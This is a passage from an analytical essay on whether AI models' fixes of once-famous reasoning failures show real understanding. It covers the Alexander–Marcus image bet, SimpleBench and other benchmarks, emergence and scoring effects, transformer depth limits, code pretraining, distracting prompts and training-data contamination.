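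Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms and result of a bet on five image prompts. One prompt asked for a picture in the style of stained glass, showing a library where a woman has a raven perched on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail.

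In June 2022, the best model got none of the five pictures right. Three months later, Alexander claimed victory using pictures from Google's Imagen, but professional evaluators at Surge AI accepted only one, of a man looking at a cat in a top hat. In January 2024, they gave OpenAI's DALL-E 3 two out of five, because the raven still had no key in its mouth and the llama had no bell on its tail. On the final day of the bet, ChatGPT 4o got all five right at the first attempt, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, confirmed that Alexander had won.

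Alexander's forecast was right about the direction but too optimistic about the timing. In 2022 Alexander expected such problems to disappear after a few months of research, and guessed that a DALL-E 3 would solve all of them. The dispute over Imagen shows why the bet needed fixed terms and an outside judge. A supporter of one side counted three successes in the pictures, while people with no stake in the bet counted one.

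In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but not that image models had mastered this kind of composition. He pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so a developer could have trained a model on many pictures like them. He asked the same model to draw a stage with, in order, a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. The model failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

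Alexander had found a similar failure before Marcus replied. ChatGPT 4o still made mistakes when the prompt asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven holding a key. Alexander compared this to a person forgetting some of a long list of instructions after hearing it once, but admitted he couldn't prove the comparison was right.

Marcus took less than an hour to find half a dozen failures that a teenager would notice, and he ended by predicting that such examples would be just as easy to find at the end of 2027. That prediction is easier to check than the one about GPT-4's unreliability. Newer models have made at least some failures harder to find. For example, Willison (2026), a software developer, posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle.

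### SimpleBench since 2024

SimpleBench is a better record of progress in text than Alexander's reruns because it is much larger and mostly private. Its makers also began by treating the low scores as a sign of a deeper problem. Philip introduced the test as "an encapsulation of the reasoning deficit" in systems like ChatGPT. People could score over 90%, while the leading models scored under 50%. The SimpleBench Team later tried a prompt written specially for the test, but it helped only slightly, and they took this as a sign that "fundamental limitations remain".

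| Model | Year | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | | 83.7% |

GPT-4o did about as well as random guessing. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, which is below chance and suggests that something about the wrong options made it more likely to pick them. Two years later, the best model made fewer than a quarter as many errors as o1-preview.

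The SimpleBench Team says in the introduction on its page that Claude Fable is the best model, with 81.9%, and that people outperform every model tested. Both statements were out of date by 8 September 2026, when the team's leaderboard showed Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, with 86.5%, above the human average and GPT-6 Astra 0.1 percentage points below it. A three-point lead over the average of nine people is too small to establish that the models are better, but the large gap of 2024 has gone.

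Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 got 53.2%, compared with 56.7% for GPT-5, though a difference of that size could be chance. The overall scores also don't show how much of the gain came from questions about space and time. A model could improve its total by learning to treat oddly worded questions more cautiously, without getting better at tracking objects.

### Tests that leave less to recall

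Some newer tests are harder to answer by remembering a similar text. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in simple games it has never seen, without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The newsletter Pure Signal AI Intelligence (2026) reported that when the test came out in March 2026, Google's Gemini Pro led the models with 0.37%, while people solved every task. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra, which appeared later that year, needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions on the levels it completed. Few people who saw the March scores would have expected this so soon.

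Other tests start from photographs. In *Blueprint-Bench*, Petersson, Backlund and colleagues (2025) gave models about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and asked for a floor plan. Each photograph has its own viewpoint, so the model has to work out which ones show the same room and which door leads where. The photographs are of a familiar kind, but a model cannot supply the plan of a particular apartment from general knowledge.

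Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, uses 50 apartments and lets the model keep notes from one to the next. Half of the score depends on which rooms connect. The scoring program counts the connections that appear in both the model's plan and the true one, then divides by the number that appear in either. Suppose a hall opens onto a kitchen, a bedroom, a bathroom and a living room, but the model connects the bathroom to the living room instead. The two plans share three of five distinct connections, which gives 0.6. The rest of the score comes from the number of doors in each room, the number of rooms and a few similar measures. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that a random plan gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

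GPT-5.5, one of the three best models when the test came out, scored 0.362. Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 0.586, the same as the human score. Five models, including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, did no better than a random plan. Nearly all models count the rooms correctly, and the weaker ones mainly make mistakes about how the rooms connect. The improvement is in the part of the task that requires combining different views, which is encouraging for Alexander's side.

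However, the people drew only 12 of the 50 apartments, so the tie would mean little if those 12 were unusually easy or hard. The notes could also help a model without improving its understanding of the photographs. Andon Labs reports that the best models use them to record how apartments are typically laid out, and a model unsure about a bathroom could guess that it opens onto the hall. The scoring ignores rotation and reflection, so a model that swapped left and right throughout an apartment would lose no points, although the same mistake would make it fail a viewpoint riddle. Nothing moves in these apartments, so the test covers the layout of a scene but not changes to it.

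*Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) describes a small robot experiment that does involve change. GPT-5.1 steered a two-wheeled robot with a camera on the front, and its task was to find a plush penguin and touch it. At each step, the model received a new photograph, all the earlier photographs and its own earlier reasoning, and could drive forwards, reverse or turn.

In one run, the penguin was slightly left of centre. The model drove the robot 60 centimetres towards it, so far that the penguin was no longer in the picture. The model reasoned that the penguin must now be off to the left, turned 25 degrees that way and found it. This resembles a riddle about a hidden object, except that the model's own movement had changed the scene and nobody described the result in words.

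The model also made a strange mistake in the same run. When the robot lost sight of the penguin again, the model turned left by only eight degrees, which was not enough. It then detected a second penguin in the distance, to the right, and headed towards it. Spinelli and Martins could not tell whether the model had confused the two penguins or given up on the first. A system that kept a good record of the room should have ruled out the nearby penguin having moved so far, but it might still have pursued the second one.

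GPT-5.1 touched the penguin in four of five attempts, and failed once when the robot got stuck against a table leg. When the task was to knock the penguin over, it succeeded in two of five attempts. In one of these runs, the robot hit the penguin, reversed to check whether it had fallen, and hit it again because it was still standing.

Spinelli and Martins regard this as compelling evidence of some spatial and physical understanding in a model that had never controlled a body. The results are hard to explain as remembered text, since nobody had written about that penguin in that room. But a robot programmed with a simple rule, to turn towards the side where it last saw its target, would also have turned left, which was the model's most impressive inference. Spinelli and Martins did not compare the model with such a rule, and ten attempts by one model are too few to measure how reliable it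 is. They describe the study as exploratory and call for more controlled experiments. A harder version might move the penguin while the robot watched and then hide it, so that it was no longer where the model last saw it.

### What past progress can establish

Alexander argues by induction. Critics have repeatedly cited a failure as a sign that the whole approach lacks something, and later models of the same general kind have then succeeded. Future models will therefore probably overcome the failures critics cite today.

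This is a good argument against treating one failure as proof of a lasting limit. If a model puts the keys in the wrong place, the cause could be a permanent inability to represent scenes or a weakness that next year's model won't have. Either could produce the same wrong answer, so the mistake alone gives little reason to prefer one explanation. But models have overcome many similar failures, which is evidence for the temporary weakness. A failure that survived several generations of much better models would be stronger evidence for Marcus, because a temporary weakness would probably have gone by then.

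The cycle is weaker evidence for the induction than it seems, because developers are most likely to work on the best-known failures, which may therefore disappear faster than failures nobody has noticed. The argument also has no deadline, so a believer can always answer a new failure by asking for another year or two. That makes it as hard to refute as the sceptics' habit of replacing each repaired example with another, unless someone sets the questions and the date in advance, as Alexander and Vitor did.

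New failures keep appearing. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, in groups of four closely related versions. They based the prompts on questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in May or June 2026. By November, the five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single attempt, which fits Alexander's cycle. But when a model had to be right on every repeat and every version, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, so they were inconsistent on questions that most people find easy. Mistakes about pictures made up 73% of the wrong answers. Only 16 of the prompts concern everyday physics, such as gravity and object permanence, which is too few to draw a conclusion about that subject alone.

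Several leading models have all failed some of the newest examples. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. The existing gaps have room for them, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered no on all three attempts. Alexander would expect a later model to answer correctly.

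Even if one does, the sceptics need not give in, as the ELIZA example shows. The history of repaired failures supports the prediction that later models will pass this test much more directly than the prediction that they will have the ability the test is meant to measure. Alexander thinks the difference shrinks as models improve. In the 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that "real understanding" is our name for matching patterns as deep as those people can match. Marcus thinks the way a model arrives at an answer still matters, because different mechanisms can give the same answer to a familiar question and different answers to a new one.

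Both sides can accept the scores and still disagree about why a model that once gave the wrong location for the keys now gives the right one. The cause could be its size, its training or the time it spends reasoning. They also disagree about how many of the right answers it remembers from similar riddles. Its answer might not change as it should if the owner took the keys home after all, and it might become wrong after thirty more movements or when the question is about somebody facing the other way. The two sides also disagree about whether the model keeps an internal record of where the keys are or works out an answer only when asked. Both compare models with people, but the quality of that comparison depends on who was in the sample and which questions they answered.

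## Why a model that failed can later succeed

An unchanged model can solve a riddle it used to fail, because its choice of words is partly random. In other cases something did change, such as the model's training, the wording of the question or how the answer was marked. Leaked answers are one possible cause and need separate tests. The other causes support quite different conclusions about whether the model can represent a scene.

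### Retesting only the failures

Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 riddles correctly. It gets about 50 right, and a critic publishes the other 50. Two years later, somebody tries those 50 again on the same model, which now gets about 25 right, so half the failures seem to have gone. If the tester had also repeated the 50 riddles the model first got right, it would have failed about 25 of them, and its total would still be about 50.

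The effect is smaller when the model's chance of success varies between riddles. A model with a 90% chance on half the riddles and a 10% chance on the rest also averages 50%, but most of its failures are on the harder half, so it would answer only about 18% of the failed riddles correctly on a retest. A model that always gives the same answer to the same riddle would fail all of them again.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to compare a model's scores under two prompts. The change in the score is R − Q, where R is the share of all questions that went from wrong to right and Q is the share that went from right to wrong. The formula works equally well for comparing two models. In the example with 100 riddles, both R and Q are 25%, so the change is zero. Someone who retests only the questions the model got wrong can measure R but not Q.

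Davis and Marcus made this objection to Scott Alexander's reruns in June 2022, writing that he was "tipping the scales". They then ran 80 of their 2020 prompts, including the ones GPT-3 had originally got right, on the then-public version of the model. It succeeded on 40 of the 80 (50%), compared with 45% of the 157 runs in 2020. The standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so a five-point gap is no evidence of improvement.

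Some answers had improved and others, like the one about the frogs, had got worse. Davis and Marcus counted three successes on the six prompts Alexander had tried, while he had given 4.5 marks. Chance explains part of the difference. Their model wrote that cranberry juice mixed with a little grape juice was "not going to taste great", which they marked as flawed, while Alexander's attempt at the same prompt had gone well. Stricter marking explains the rest. Alexander gave half a mark to the answer about a lawyer in a bathing suit, but Davis and Marcus failed a very similar answer, partly because it added that a court might allow swimwear in hot weather.

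Davis and Marcus scored answers so strictly that a model could improve a good deal before its score rose, so their totals may also have hidden a real change. They noticed that the 2022 model strayed off topic less, gave fewer absurd answers and made subtler mistakes. In one prompt, a restaurant customer has cold tomato soup and no spoon. The model suggested asking the waiter for a spoon or, if there wasn't one, a fork, and they marked the answer wrong because of the fork.

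Selective retesting is therefore a good reason to distrust Alexander's small sample, but it can't explain the rise on SimpleBench from 17.8% to 86.6%, because each of those models answered the whole test rather than only the questions an earlier model had failed.

### Answers that need every step to be right

Some riddles take several steps in a row, and a mistake in any of them makes the final answer wrong. If a riddle has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the riddle with probability p¹⁰.

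| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

A model whose accuracy on each step rises from 0.90 to 0.99 goes from failing most of these riddles to passing nearly all of them. An earlier rise from 0.50 to 0.80 was larger but left the score on whole riddles very low. Anyone who looked only at complete answers would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

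Researchers have argued about such jumps since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and the smaller models' results could not have been extended to predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the reported jumps came from how the answers were scored. They assumed that a model's chance p of producing the right token (a small piece of text) rises smoothly as the model grows. If an answer is k tokens long, exact-match accuracy is then roughly pᵏ, which stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply. If the same answers are scored by counting wrong tokens, the expected count is about k(1 − p), which falls steadily.

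Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models of the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion adjustable values, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only a fully correct answer counted, accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. When they rescored the same answers by how many edits would turn each one into the correct number, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models did slightly better than chance. Earlier tests had too few questions to detect this.

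The same pattern appeared in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Over 92% of the jumps that researchers had identified there occurred under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. The numbered boxes test uses exact match and SimpleBench uses multiple choice, so both could exaggerate how suddenly a model improves.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports scores for 19 models. Scores were near zero for models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and rose abruptly above that. But when the researchers fitted a trend line to the 14 weaker models, it correctly predicted how the best five would do on every intermediate step, though not on the final answer.

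Several studies have found jumps in performance that remain when the scoring changes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* rescored three tasks to give partial credit, and all three still showed a jump. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other examples, including arithmetic with remainders and questions about the periodic table.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared them by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. On four of 12 tests, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, they also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This score is continuous,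 with no pass mark, but it began to rise at the same loss.

The other eight tests improved smoothly from the start. One was HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can tell what is likely to happen next in an everyday scene. That makes it the closest of the 12 tests to the riddles about objects. Its smooth improvement is some reason to expect common sense of that kind to grow gradually, although HellaSwag is easier than many of the riddles.

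Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models, and those of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on numbers of 40. At many sizes, they split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, even under a continuous score. Larger models were more likely to succeed, so the chance of learning the skill rose gradually with size, although each model either learned it or did not. A company usually trains one model of each size, so when one model fails a riddle and the next solves it, luck in training may be part of the reason.

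Zhao and colleagues found the same split with a small language model. They made 80 copies, reset the final layers of each to random values, trained all the layers of each copy further, and tested the copies on multiple-choice exam questions. One group scored close to zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because those copies had not learned to answer in the required form. Some sudden improvements on multiple-choice tests may therefore reflect learning the required answer format.

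Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the model still got better at the individual steps, and the scoring rule only made the improvement look abrupt. A model that gets nine steps in ten right solves only 35% of ten-step riddles, so its failures don't show that it lacks the ability. Success on short riddles doesn't show that a model can follow any scene either, because a model that solves 90% of ten-step riddles would solve only 37% of riddles with 100 steps.

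A riddle with a single decision has a threshold too. If a model always gives its most likely answer, and it gives "drive" a probability of 49% and "walk" 51%, it will always say to walk to the car wash. If the probability of "drive" then rises by two points, the model will answer correctly every time.

### Room to work things out

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model updates its representation of every token using information from the tokens before it. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. Llama models with about seven billion adjustable values have 32 layers, and those with 70 billion have 80. A longer story adds tokens for the model to process side by side, but it doesn't add layers.

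This is a problem for state tracking, which seems to require one update after another. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) expresses an update as sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), meaning that the new state depends on the previous state and the latest event. In a shell game, somebody hides a ball under one of three cups and swaps the cups. A person who follows the ball through 100 swaps makes 100 updates in order, but a model with 32 layers has only 32 stages to do the same work before producing a token.

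A quicker method is to combine swaps before working out where the ball is. Suppose the cups in the first and second places swap, and then the cups now in the second and third places swap. Together, the two swaps move the first cup to third place, the second to first and the third to second. One layer could combine the swaps in pairs, the next could combine the pairs into groups of four, and so on. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* derives a minimum of log₂(n + 1) layers, rounded up, for a chain of n changes that each depend on the one before. That is four layers for 12 changes and seven for 100. The proof assumes that a layer starts out able to look back only one link in the chain.

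Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can solve problems of this kind if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for sequences of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for about 440,000. A transformer with the right internal values could therefore follow most short riddles without writing out intermediate steps. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find those values, and a real model also needs some of its layers to understand the English.

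No fixed number of layers is likely to be enough for inputs of unlimited length. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) traces this limit to the way transformers process all the tokens of a text at once, which also lets developers train them on so much text. As a result, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that a large number of processors could finish together in a fixed number of stages. Computer scientists call this class of problems TC⁰. Under a standard but unproved conjecture, general state tracking is outside it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still put transformers that answer immediately in this class.

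A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it computes the next token with a new pass through all its layers and can use the earlier results. In the shell game, the model can write that the ball is under the second cup after the first swap. It then only has to apply the next swap to that position.

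How much this helps depends on how many steps the model writes, according to another paper by the same two researchers, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can track any system with a fixed set of possible states, such as three cups and a ball. If it grows as a power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which include most practical calculations.

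*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested whether models trained on ordinary text gain in this way. In one task, three people stand in a line, pairs of them swap places, and the model must say whether one person is now to the left or right of another. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives each model's accuracy over 50 stories.

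| Model | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 54% | 48% | 45% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 with chain of thought | 97% | 85% | 56% | 45% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 82% | 54% | 66% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B with chain of thought | 96% | 86% | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 was nearly always right when nobody moved, so it understood the question, but it was guessing after one swap. Llama 3 70B was guessing after two swaps, but when it wrote out its reasoning, it was still right 84% of the time after ten. We would expect this if Llama could apply a single swap but had nowhere to store the result without writing it down.

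The other two models fit the theory less neatly. A chain of thought helped GPT-3.5 with one swap but hardly at all with five, so writing out the steps is of little use to a model that often gets individual steps wrong. GPT-4o did just as well without an instruction to reason as with one. A deep network can combine ten swaps internally, so GPT-4o's success is consistent with the proofs, but the experiment can't show whether it combined them that way.

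Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the benefit with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives a number for each of many common words, and has to add up the numbers for a list of words. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle even four words when it had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, handled over 100 words, Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432, and GPT-5 handled more than 2,100.

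Their experiments also showed a flaw in the simple p¹⁰ calculation. When models not trained to reason kept a running total over many turns, their accuracy on each new word fell. Some of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. To find out whether earlier mistakes also mattered, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not. So besides giving a model extra room, training it to reason stops one mistake from leading to others.

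A shortage of layers explains failures on long histories much better than failures on the early riddles. In one early riddle, the keys are left at the pub and never move, so a shortage of layers can't be why GPT-2 said they were in a tower in England.

### What models learn from code

A model can also improve because its training gave it better practice at tracking state, which computer programs often require. A program may set x to 3, add 2 to it, copy the result into y and then print y. To predict what follows, a model has to track the current value of each variable, and one wrong value can make the prediction wrong. In stories, losing track of an object is usually less likely to cause a wrong prediction.

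Kim and Schuster suspected that training on code was why GPT-3.5 could track the contents of the numbered boxes and GPT-3 could not, but OpenAI had published too little about either model for them to check. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, they and Shubham Toshniwal therefore compared pairs of openly available models. Developers had made one model in each pair by training the other further on code. Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 trained on about 500 billion more tokens, mostly code.

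The medium and large versions of Code Llama did consistently better than Llama 2 on boxes whose contents had changed, and the code-trained DeepSeek model beat its base model. Boxes that never changed didn't help compare the largest models, because Llama 2 70B got nearly all of them right. Extra computation can't explain Code Llama's gains, because it has the same layers as Llama 2 and had to state the contents without first reasoning in writing.

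The smallest models benefited little from training on code. The seven-billion-parameter Code Llama and the eight-billion-parameter CodeGemma improved mainly on boxes affected by only one or two operations. Extra training on mathematics had no consistent effect. One small Llama model got 4.3% of the changed boxes right before training on arithmetic and 5.9% after it, which is no better than the guesser that picks from nearby words. Further training to follow instructions helped the base models more than the code models, but the best result, 64.9% on changed boxes, came from a large Code Llama trained both on code and to follow instructions.

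These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of code. The mathematical training sets were mostly far smaller, so mathematics may have helped less because there was less of it. The study also had no models trained on hundreds of billions of extra tokens of ordinary prose, so any large addition of text might have helped. The improvement is real either way, and it is unlikely to come from remembered answers, because a program generates the boxes at random and few programs on the internet describe a brain moving from Box 2 to Box 5.

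### Knowledge that goes unused

A model may have learned the relevant fact and still give the wrong answer because something else in the question misleads it. If this is the cause, a small change in the wording could correct the answer without teaching the model anything new.

Wu and colleagues built SaliTrap, a test released in July 2026, to investigate this. Each of its 1,145 questions asks for help with a plan that can't work. For example, someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, light a cigarette lighter 50 metres under the sea, buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. The questions include many quantities, times and prices that could lead a model to start calculating. A model passes if it points out the impossibility and doesn't give a plan or result that ignores it.

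The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight of the 12 scored below 30%. Models did worse on questions with more numbers. They also did worse when a tool lacked a necessary property, such as a spoon with holes that can't hold water, than when an action broke a rule, such as paying with a picture.

Wu and colleagues say they designed the test to expose weaknesses, so these percentages do not estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. They had a strong reasoning model attempt every candidate question, kept the ones it failed, and had another model rewrite the ones it passed to make the trap less obvious. They then favoured the questions that produced the most serious failures. Selecting questions this way guarantees some failures. It is the reverse of Alexander's selection, which guarantees some successes by retesting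 old failures.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models already had the knowledge they needed. They took the cases in which a model had mentioned the problem but helped with the plan anyway, and gave them to the same model again in different forms. One version asked only about the underlying fact, without the task. Another told the model what the trap was. In both versions, each of the four models tested gave a fully correct answer in more than 90% of the cases it had previously failed. A gentler hint to consider whether the plan was feasible worked as well for two of the four.

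Telling a model about the trap gives away most of the answer, so asking only about the underlying fact is better evidence of what it knows. But Wu and colleagues asked that question only in cases where the model had already shown it knew the fact by mentioning it. These cases made up 13.2% of the test for Claude Opus 4.6 and 16.1% for DeepSeek-R1. In another 41.1% and 59.7% of cases, respectively, the models worked through the impossible plan without objecting, and Wu and colleagues did not ask them about the facts involved. They conclude that models fail because the knowledge they have isn't drawn out, not because they lack it. Their experiment establishes this for the cases where the model noticed the trap, but these two models far more often raised no objection.

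Wu and colleagues also added a general instruction to check first whether a task was possible, and two models improved substantially. But every question in SaliTrap contains a trap, so a model would also improve if it started rejecting every plan. That kind of gain may disappear when each trap is paired with a version in which the plan works.

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, ran a smaller experiment on one riddle that does have a workable answer. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 100 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. Jo ran each version of the prompt 20 times.

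| What the prompt added | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user and the parked car | 6 |
| The role and a reasoning template | 17 |
| The role, the template and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and some further background | 20 |

The template, which comes from advice for job interviews, makes the model describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. It contains no information about cars, yet it helped far more than telling the model that the user's car was in the driveway. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task as something the person needed to do. Once the model had written that the car must get there, that sentence was part of its input when it chose between walking and driving.

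After each failure, Jo also asked the model how the car would get washed if its owner walked. With the bare prompt, the model had been wrong all 20 times, and it corrected itself 19 times when asked this question. Jo acknowledges that the question is leading, but it could not have helped much if the model had not learned that a car must be present to be washed.

A second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the benefit can easily disappear. Jo ran the template on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 attempts. Jo then placed the same template inside an interview-coaching program's instructions, which were more than 60 lines long. The model was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile, and in six with another.

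Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before the reasoning that could improve it. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, stated that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

This explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test it by removing only the instruction to answer first. The longer prompt also asked for most answers in 30 to 60 words and had the model play a job candidate, and either could have lowered the score. Jo also did not try Sonnet 4.6 without a template, so the newer model may account for part of the perfect score. Both studies used one riddle and models from one company. Still, the fall from 100% to between 0 and 30% is much too large to be chance, and the model's knowledge did not change between the two prompts. A single success or failure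 on the car wash riddle is therefore weak evidence of what a model knows.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause would produce a different result if someone repeated the riddle under the right conditions. The most useful comparisons test both the old model and the new one, which can be difficult because companies withdraw old models.

| Possible cause | What to do | Result that would support it |
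|---|---|---|
| Selective retesting | Run the old model several times on every question, including its earlier successes | It also "fixes" many failures, and loses about as many successes |
| A scoring threshold | Score each step, or record the probability of the right answer | These had been rising steadily before complete answers became correct |
| More room to compute | Vary the number of changes that depend on one another, with and without written reasoning | Writing helps most when the chain is long |
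| Better practice in training | Train two copies of a model on equal amounts of code and prose | The copy trained on code does better at the same length of answer |
| Unused knowledge | Ask the old model for the relevant fact without the distracting task | It already knew the fact that its answer ignored |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks before calling an improvement sudden. Researchers should separate easy questions from hard ones, because averaging the two can create a jump that neither group has. They should also vary the wording and remove worked examples from the prompt, because a model may have become better at copying a demonstrated method.

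Written reasoning is the hardest kind of evidence to interpret because it can help in two ways. It lets a model record intermediate results, and it can lead the model to consider a fact it had overlooked. The car wash riddle requires only one inference, about where the car must be, so Jo's template probably helped by bringing up an overlooked fact. The line of people in Rezaee and colleagues' task involves no such fact, so writing probably helped Llama 3 70B by letting it record intermediate results. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by giving a model a one-sentence reminder of the relevant fact. If the reminder works as well as a long chain of thought, the model did not need to record intermediate results.

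Several causes can also act together. A developer might train a new model on more code and also train it to reason at length. If its accuracy on each step then rose from 0.90 to 0.99, it would solve nearly all the ten-step riddles on a critic's list of failures. No one could tell from the scores whether both changes mattered or only one. Developers rarely publish models that differ in just one respect, but the pairs of Llama models with and without code are informative because they come close.

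## Telling reasoning from a remembered answer

A model trained on a riddle and its solution can give the right answer without reasoning about the scene. The car wash riddle went viral, so the training data of later models probably includes it, along with articles explaining why the owner should drive. A right answer from one of these models is much weaker evidence of reasoning than it would have been before anyone posted the riddle.

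A model may also remember a method that works for a whole family of puzzles. It still has to apply that method to the details of each new puzzle, whereas a remembered answer is right only if the details haven't changed. Most tests for contamination therefore change the details and compare the scores.

### How a published riddle reaches a model

Most riddles probably reach a model in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from text gathered from the internet. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected 97 famous logic puzzles, many of which appear on several websites, including Wikipedia.

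Developers seldom publish their training text, but a model's answers sometimes show that the text included a particular puzzle. Malek and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 an altered version of a question about Linda, a politically active woman. The original asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The answer is a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The altered version states that Linda is a feminist, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist. o1 called this a version of the "Linda problem", explained the logic of the original and chose bank teller.

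A developer can search the training text for exact copies of a test and delete them, but reworded copies that require the same reasoning are harder to find. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes several ways to make such copies of a logic puzzle, including paraphrasing the clues and shuffling their order.

Developers can also train a model on riddles later, when they fine-tune it on chosen examples. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) used a program to generate river-crossing puzzles as training data. Some of them began with part of the group already across, so that the model would learn the rules of crossing instead of memorising one sequence of moves. A puzzle generator can therefore supply training data as easily as test questions, but the paper is not evidence that companies train their models on the riddles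 critics use.

When a viral failure disappears, people often suspect that the company has added the answer by hand, but this hasn't been proved. Scott Alexander tested GPT-3 on similar, unpublished prompts and found no sign of it. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) asked whether developers had made specific fixes, and found that models did far better on well-known puzzles than on close variants. They took this as evidence of overfitting, but ordinary training on a web full of these puzzles would produce the same pattern without any patch.

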